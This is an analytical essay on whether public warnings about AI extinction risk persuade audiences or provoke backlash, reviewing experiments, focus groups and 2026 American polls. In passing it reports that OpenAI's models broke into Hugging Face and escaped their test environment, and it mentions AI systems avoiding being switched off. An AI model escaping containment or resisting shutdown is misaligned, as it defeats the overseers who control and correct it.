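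Readers did find the fearful article less credible, and this partly offset its effect. The student used mediation analysis, the method behind the estimates of how forceful wording works through anger. It splits the effect of an article into separate routes:

effect on perceived risk = (change in fear × effect of fear) + (change in credibility × effect of credibility) + any remaining effect

The fearful article frightened people, which made them see more risk, but it also lost credibility, and people who found an article less credible saw less risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fearful article raises fear by 1.5 points more than the hopeful one, and that each point of fear adds 0.4 points of perceived risk. Fear then adds 0.60 points. If credibility is 0.5 points lower and each point is worth 0.3 points of perceived risk, lower credibility subtracts 0.15, a quarter of the increase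 from fear, leaving a gain of 0.45. Fear also had the larger effect in the experiment, which is why the least credible article still raised perceived risk the most.

As with the estimates for forceful wording, the size of each route's effect is uncertain because the student randomly assigned only the articles, not people's reactions to them. Low credibility is also not evidence of reactance.

The most effective tone depended on the policy the student asked about. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant differences between them. The hopeful article had the highest average, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would work. The fearful article did best at increasing support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Feinberg and Willer's theory about climate messages would predict that a dire article with no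 solution would backfire, at least among people who strongly believe the world is just. The fearful article offered no solution and still raised concern on average, but the student did not analyze just-world believers separately.

The study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The student also admitted testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

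### Appeals to expert opinion

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement relied on the authority of its signatories. Appeals to authority did worst in a rough test of arguments for AI risk.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated the chance again. One of the eleven was a control. It was introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI could contribute a lot to music production.

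In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this favourable to the arguments would occur about 3 percent of the time. This is modest evidence that the arguments persuaded people.

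The 15 percent who lowered their estimates were not necessarily reacting against the argument. Some participants answered with a slider, and their estimates moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Some changes made little sense. One participant called an argument fairly compelling and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising participants' estimates. A reader of the post suggested that it may have failed because participants believed it. According to the argument, experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent. Most participants were therefore already more pessimistic than the experts in the example, and those who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimates.

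Its last place may also be partly luck. Each argument had only about 45 readers. The irrelevant music argument ranked third from bottom at raising estimates but third from top when people rated how compelling the arguments were, so small differences between the real arguments don't mean much.

Counterarguments had a much clearer effect. In the first poll, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the objections, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Most people who hear a public warning about AI also hear from critics such as Marcus or Ng. If concern falls after a public controversy, the critics may have persuaded people without the warning itself having backfired.

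The choice of experts may matter too. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The first version cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second version replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and warnings that had sounded like fearmongering now seemed plausible to them.

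This fits the idea that people doubt executives who warn about their own products and want evidence instead. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It reported no group sizes and had no comparison group, so the result can't be attributed to the Hugging Face story alone. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people could reject the warning and still support what the campaigners wanted.

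Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59 percent of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's expert warning and 26 percent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, mentioned by 36 percent, was that other problems deserved priority, particularly climate change. People can disagree about priorities without feeling that a warning threatens their freedom, so reactance isn't needed to explain this objection.

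### Warnings read by AI experts

Experts should be easier to persuade if people resist warnings because they don't understand the subject, but they could also be harder to persuade because many have a settled view and a career to defend. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics. About one in ten of those he emailed responded.

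Severin Field randomly gave each person one of four readings. One, by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI will not share human aims. Bill Joy's essay warned about several technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's described a vivid near-future scenario. The baseline was a WIRED article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, people rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

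None of the readings changed opinions significantly. There was a slight trend towards greater concern, but only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text. With groups that small, Field had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two readings only if it was at least about 0.84 standard deviations, or roughly one point on his five-point scale. He would probably have missed a moderate effect, whether persuasive or boomerang.

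In the written comments, one expert complained that a text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another said it smelled of "bullshit thinking" and objected to how it extended past trends into the future. Like the comments under the German climate posts, these could come from reactance or from ordinary disagreement, but the average opinion did not turn against the warnings.

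Experts rated Russell's text the most convincing of the four readings, though the differences were not significant. This is compatible with the poor result for the argument from expert opinion in the AI Impacts polls, since Russell gave reasons, while that argument mainly reported what experts believe.

Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. Only 21 percent knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. He suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. The reverse is also possible, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

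### The Harvard event

A survey at a Harvard book talk included both newcomers and experts. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard science educator, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

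The survey asked attendees to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, or from 50 to 70 percent using each range's midpoint. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The change in the median looks larger because the median can only move by whole ranges. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times.

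The changes differed with how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Kestin and Soares write that 20 percent of self-described experts moved down and none moved up, but that 20 percent is two people. If each had been equally likely to move in either direction, both would have moved down a quarter of the time, so chance could easily explain the result.

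Even if the drop was real, resistance may not have caused it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts got more out of the objections raised on stage. Kestin had asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. An expert who had heard Soares's case many times could have learned something new only from the objections. Knowing whether the two people were annoyed would help test for reactance, but the survey didn't measure annoyance.

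The movement among newcomers is harder to attribute to chance, but the event had no comparison group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. Those who chose to attend a talk with that title were also unusual. Their median estimate beforehand was 50 percent, against 5 percent when researchers put a similar question to AI experts in 2023. Forty people filled in only the first survey, so their opinions afterwards are unknown, and anyone who left in irritation would be among them.

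Even so, the event is weak evidence against the fear that blunt warnings repel newcomers to the subject. Soares's thesis is very blunt, and none of the 16 people who knew little or nothing about it beforehand lowered their estimate. They also heard objections, as the participants in the first AI Impacts poll did, but at Harvard the speaker could answer them.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

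Wilson's pilot study had the most impressive results of any of these tests, though its evidence is among the weakest. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts: a summary of expert opinion, an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about humanity gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79 percent said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 percent who were "much more concerned". In the main AI Impacts poll, only 20 percent raised their estimates.

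The texts differed, but so did the way the researchers measured change. To know what a text did, a researcher needs this calculation:

effect = (readers' concern after − before) − (comparison group's concern after − before)

AI Impacts asked separately about people's concern before and after reading, while Wilson asked people after they had finished reading to judge how much their concern had changed. Someone who was already worried, and had just read something worrying, might easily answer "more concerned" even if their level of concern was the same. Others may have given that answer out of politeness, since 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

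Wilson also had no comparison group, so there is no baseline to subtract from the 79 percent. He could have given 25 people a text about AI and music and asked them the same question. If half of them had also said they were more concerned, the 79 percent would be much less impressive.

His statistics don't solve this problem either. He cites an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228, which he calls medium, as evidence that short texts can change minds, but Cohen's *f* measures how much the four groups differed from each other. It would be zero if all four texts had persuaded everyone equally, or if none had persuaded anybody. The differences between the texts weren't significant (*p* = .179), though the story about gradual loss of control had the highest average.

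A similar problem affects a chatbot that argues for taking AI risk seriously and then asks users how much it changed their minds. In the comments on *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025), Mikhail Samin acknowledged that some users answer zero because they already agreed. He found it suspicious that some AI safety researchers gave high ratings, since they presumably already agreed too. He was most concerned that users who give a rating may differ from those who don't.

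Self-reports are just as poor at detecting a boomerang effect. Someone who says "this made me less worried" may be expressing contempt for the author, even though their level of worry hasn't changed.

### Tests of style and storytelling

Two other groups of researchers varied how people read about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if a writer describes an AI system as thinking and deciding. Between January and May 2026, they gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such language. The wording made little or no difference to what people thought of AI.

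To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on the dangers of AI. One excerpt compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action. These readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the answers were that many times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't.

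They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, but this result is less reliable. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the later questions may have drawn gloomier answers. The result on losing control of AI was inconclusive and is hard to interpret for the same reason. The question about society was identical both times. But the analysis compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so answering a long survey about AI could itself have made them gloomier.

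Hou and colleagues conclude that people may respond more to what a text says than to its style. That matches the message test in which the theme mattered more than the wording. But the finding concerns whether a writer says that AI "thinks", which is unrelated to how hard the writer pushes the reader, so it doesn't show that forceful wording is harmless.

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one danger, such as a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Half the stories followed a single victim and half gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more on the researchers' scale than those with statistics. The researchers estimated that 0.04 of those points came from the stories being more vivid. The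 most compelling story was about one victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, even though it was the only one set in the future.

An advantage of 0.06 points is tiny, and none of these stories was about extinction. But the results suggest that a story about one person could provide the personal connection that Trippenbach and colleagues thought was missing from warnings of an AI takeover.

### A month later

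Most of these researchers measured opinions within minutes of the reading. The exception is an experiment that Scott Alexander reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) on his blog at the time, Slate Star Codex. More than 3,000 of his readers took part. The last digit of their birth date determined whether they read one of four essays on AI risk or a placebo essay about whether the universe is a simulation.

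Concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and people who had read about AI risk were significantly more concerned than the placebo group. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later. The effect should have disappeared or reversed if irritation at a persuasive essay had gradually turned into opposition. But more than a third of participants did not return for the second survey, and those who disliked the essays may have been the least likely to return. Alexander's readers were also unusually receptive to the messenger and the subject, so other audiences might forget faster.

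The comments under his report contain the clearest account of a reader feeling pushed. One reader stopped partway through an essay because its author wrongly told her that she expected a superintelligent machine to realise that making paperclips is a stupid goal. "I'm not five years old", she replied, adding that she felt patronised. She also disliked the essay's list of worried authorities, since she couldn't tell whether the author had picked only those who agreed with him.

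She complained that the essay was condescending but did not object to its frightening conclusion. Buck Shlegeris had warned Soares about being condescending. The essay lost more of its effect over the month than the others did, which Alexander attributed to noise, but its readers were still more concerned than people who had read about simulations.

### What the researchers didn't measure

None of these researchers randomly assigned people to read either a mild or a forceful version of the same warning. The comparison of fearful and hopeful articles came closest, but the articles differed in content as well as tone. A warning could therefore have raised concern overall while also causing a reactance effect that went undetected, of the size found in health research (perhaps 2 to 4 points out of 100).

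Researchers could easily fill this gap by adding Dillard and Shen's freedom-threat items to any of these surveys, along with a few questions about anger and the speaker's motives.

| Study | Comparison without a warning | Measured anger, freedom threat or perceived manipulation | Varied forcefulness | Followed people over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes, no headlines | No | No | No |
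| Oxford dissertation | Yes, control group | Measured fear, hope and credibility | No, varied emotional tone | No |
| AI Impacts | Yes, argument about music | No | No | No |
| Field | Yes, WIRED article | No, but invited criticism of the text | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | No | No | No | No, same evening only |
| Wilson | No | No | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Not in the analysis of the Doomsday packet | No | No, varied human-like descriptions of AI | No |
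| Ward and colleagues | No | No, measured vividness and perceived control | No, varied the type of victim | No |
| Engagious | No | No, but some reactions concerned fearmongering | No, changed the evidence | No |
| Slate Star Codex | Yes, placebo essay | No, but some readers complained in comments | No | Yes, one month |

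## What happened to public opinion after the warnings of September 2026

In most of the experiments, people read a warning by itself and gave their opinions minutes later, whereas the public heard the warnings of September 2026 together with replies from critics, politicians and AI companies. In polls over the following month, most Americans saw a real danger. Where pollsters had asked the same question before, concern had risen or stayed about the same. But no poll can show what people would have thought if Jacob Coxon had resigned without saying why.

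### The resignation and the "psy-op" theory

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million views within about a day and a half, and *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), put the total at 169 million by 13 September. These totals can include repeat views by the same person, but they are far higher than those for two earlier resignations over safety that Lichtenberg (2026) used for comparison in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

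People with more authority than Coxon then backed him. Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the essay. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", while President Trump played down the danger.

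Some critics, including The Daily Wire, called the episode an "op" or "psy-op" (psychological operation), meaning that somebody had planned it to manipulate the public. A week after the resignation, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a more detailed accusation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He wrote that he had at first taken the story more or less at face value. After his son looked into it, he concluded that Coxon had belonged to an organised ideological group before he worked at either company, and that effective altruists had helped him manipulate the media. Goertzel still thought that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

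Goertzel blames a movement that wants to slow AI companies down, whereas in the theory that AI warnings are a sales pitch, the companies gain from the alarm. If Goertzel is right that Coxon feared AI before joining the industry, Coxon didn't invent the fear to raise Anthropic's value. But Coxon's resignation would then be weaker evidence about what he saw there, because he arrived expecting the worst.

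Goertzel's change of mind also shows how persuasion knowledge works. He had learned nothing new about AI, but he discounted the story because he had formed a new view of who was speaking and why. He describes a lower opinion of the messengers, which is different from being less worried about AI.

### Five American polls

The earliest of the five polls began five days after Coxon's posts. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the fullest breakdown of the answers. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, a total of 63 percent. Landymore adds that 22 percent saw a very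 small risk or none.

Four more polls followed, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
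|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worried about it |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents, 29 percent of Republicans |
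| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38 percent very concerned, 35 percent somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Pace of AI development | 64 percent said "too fast" |

Politico's 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that concern grew during September. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance might call that a moderate risk and also say they were somewhat concerned. The answers also don't support Landymore's headline, which says most Americans are "terrified". The 38 percent who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned come closer to that description, and they are a large minority.

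The gap between the parties also depends on the question, so a journalist could use the polls to report either that fear of AI crosses party lines or that it divides the country. In Politico's poll, about as many Trump voters as Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, but Harris voters were more likely to see at least a moderate risk (70 percent to 60). On whether to pause development, the gap was 14 points (58 percent to 44). In the Economist/YouGov poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious.

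Most people wanted developers to slow down. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted development to slow but not stop completely. Few people seem to have concluded that AI should never have existed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in a July 2026 survey that 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

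On 10 September, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". It reported that worry about AI was growing in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, an article prompted by that week's warnings. Three years earlier, after six years of asking, YouGov (2023) had also found a 10-point rise in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction that year, but ChatGPT was also new and improving quickly, and YouGov mentioned both. A general backlash against the warnings should have lowered these figures.

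### Worried about AI, suspicious of its makers

Politico's pollsters also asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of Americans said these leaders genuinely believe it, while 26 percent said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore calls the sceptics "a loud minority", but they are still about a quarter of the public, and any of them might discount the next warning before hearing the argument for it.

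The question had no obvious place for Goertzel's view that a sincere person took part in a planned campaign. It was also about industry leaders, not employees who resign. So although the 26 percent is a fair measure of how many people suspect a sales pitch, it is a poor measure of how many thought Coxon was part of a psy-op.

People who distrust the speaker don't necessarily reject the warning. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Together these shares come to more than 100 percent, so many people must belong to both groups:

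smallest possible overlap = 73 + 74 − 100 = 47 percent

So at least 47 percent of Americans both distrusted AI's leaders and feared what AI might do. Some may have been afraid partly because they distrusted the people in charge. This also makes the two polls easier to reconcile, since someone can believe that Amodei means what he says and still not trust him to build the technology he fears.

The same arithmetic shows that people can support regulation without sharing the fear. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not at all concerned about human survival. At least 11 percent of the public, or 44 percent of the unconcerned, therefore held both views. In Engagious's focus groups over the summer, participants had also backed safety policies whether or not the talk of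 catastrophe convinced them.

It would be useful to know how worried the 26 percent who suspected marketing were. If they saw as much danger as everyone else, they would have rejected the warnings without becoming less worried. If they saw much less, their suspicion might have lowered their concern, or they might have been suspicious because they were unconcerned to begin with. Someone who already thinks AI is harmless needs some explanation for why its makers call it deadly, and marketing is an obvious one.

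### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

The nearest thing to a backlash in these polls appears in a comparison by ideology. In one survey, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI could wipe out humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern in 2023 with concern in September 2026.

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
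|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42 percent | 61 percent | +19 points |
| Conservatives | 45 percent | 44 percent | −1 point |
| Liberals minus conservatives | −3 points | +17 points | +20 points |

In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals, but by 2026 they were much less worried. The two groups diverged mainly because liberals became more worried, which accounts for 19 of the 20 points by which the gap changed. Conservatives hardly moved, though someone who saw only the 2026 figures might think that the warnings had turned them against the message.

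A pollster looking for a boomerang effect would want to see conservative concern well below 45 percent. How far below depends on the number of people in each survey. If each had included 400 conservatives, the margin of error on the change would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points

On that assumption, a fall to about 38 percent would have been hard to dismiss as chance. Sampling error could easily explain a one-point fall, but the liberals' 19-point rise is far too large for that.

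Even 38 percent would have shown only that conservatives had become less worried, and not that warnings were the reason. A change between two polls has several causes at once:

change in concern = effect of the warnings + effect of everything else

If job losses and stronger AI systems alone would have raised conservative concern from 45 to 55 percent, the warnings must have lowered it by 11 points to produce the 44 percent that YouGov found, a large boomerang effect. If Trump's enthusiasm for AI would instead have lowered concern to 40 percent, the warnings raised it by 4 points. YouGov's figures fit both explanations. To choose between them, researchers would need conservatives who hadn't heard the warnings, but after 169 million views they would be hard to find and probably unusual.

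Trump's influence is a simpler explanation for the flat line than reactance. He has dismissed warnings of extinction and treats AI as an economic and technological priority, and many conservatives trust him more than they trust a researcher from Anthropic. A conservative could believe Trump over Coxon without feeling that Coxon threatened their freedom. Some liberals may also have grown warier of AI because Trump promoted it. The people in each group have also changed a little since 2023, as some Americans stopped calling themselves liberal or conservative and others started.

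Conservatives who hadn't become more worried may still have taken the risk seriously. In Politico's poll, 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Slightly more of them wanted a pause (44 percent) than continued development (40 percent), though a 4-point lead among one group of voters could easily be chance.

### What else was changing people's minds

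Americans had been turning against AI for at least a year before Coxon resigned. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked again in September, the figure was 53 percent, so the warnings neither extended nor reversed the earlier rise.

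Opinion on the pace of AI was similarly steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64 percent in October. These were different pollsters asking slightly different questions, which can affect the results. YouGov (2026) had found 71 percent in early May, so comparing that poll with AP-NORC's would suggest a 7-point drop that may not have happened.

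The steady answer about daily life is evidence against the idea that the warnings set off a broad swing in AI's favour. It doesn't prove that they had no effect, because neither of these questions mentions extinction, and a person can become more afraid of a catastrophe in ten years' time without thinking any worse of the chatbot they use at work.

Worry about jobs was one reason for the earlier rise. Seven in ten Americans said in March that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

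Lichtenberg reports that in three separate opinion trackers, a majority also turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 77 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices, and other pollsters found that at least 71 percent opposed a data centre in their area. Lichtenberg thinks this backlash gave Coxon a more receptive audience than Geoffrey Hinton had when he left Google in 2023.

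In Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), the site's editor, Josh Marshall, describes opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as "two distinct channels" of hostility to AI. The reasons do seem distinct, because people can resent a higher electricity bill without believing in superintelligence. Their answers to pollsters are harder to separate, because someone who is furious about a data centre may choose the most pessimistic option on any question about AI, including one about human extinction.

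AI systems had also given people new reasons to worry. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Many people who heard Coxon's warning in September had therefore already heard about a real incident of the kind he feared, and a poll can't separate the effect of his warning from that of the incident.

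The amount of coverage may also have affected public opinion. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. This can happen with true claims as well as false ones. If it happened in September, some of the concern that pollsters recorded may have come from repetition and could fade as coverage declines. To find out, pollsters would need to ask the same question about extinction several months later.

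### People the averages could hide

Some people may have hardened against the warnings without this showing in the totals. If 10 of every 100 conservatives became concerned about extinction between 2023 and 2026 while 11 stopped being concerned, YouGov would have recorded the same one-point change that it did. Its comparison also counts people only as concerned or not concerned, so it misses anyone who went from mildly doubtful in 2023 to scornful by 2026.

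Only 11 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned at all about AI threatening human survival, and some of them must have thought so before September. A boomerang effect could therefore have pushed only a small minority to that extreme. The polls don't rule out a milder effect, in which someone who was very concerned became only somewhat concerned because the alarm annoyed them.

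Pollsters could look for people who became less worried after a warning by interviewing the same group before and after it. This would show how many people became more or less worried, but not why. Pollsters would also need to ask whether people felt pressured, since someone might have become less worried because they lost interest in AI or found Gary Marcus convincing.

### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

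Three months before Coxon resigned, the magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters, from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues. The 25 percent in the headline of The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) are the voters who said extinction was likely but did not list AI.

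Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction likely. Most of them, 25 percent of all voters, ranked two other issues higher, and the remaining 2 percent gave AI priority. Altogether, 6 percent of voters gave AI priority, so most of those who did, about 4 percent of voters, must have had some other reason. This supports Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that fear of extinction rarely makes people treat AI as a political priority.

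These voters told a pollster that AI would probably wipe out humanity, a gloomier view than Hubinger's, and then put something else first. Reactance would have led them to reject the claim, so the low ranking should not be read as resistance to the warnings.

"Don't care" is also a harsh description of them. The survey allowed each voter two issues, so someone who can't pay the rent may put prices and housing first while also worrying about AI. Others may think that no politician can stop AI, or that extinction is likely but far off. Some may have said "likely" without thinking much about it, in which case the 27 percent is inflated and there is less of a contradiction to explain.

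Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. The same survey partly supports his view. In most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already have the most exposure to AI.
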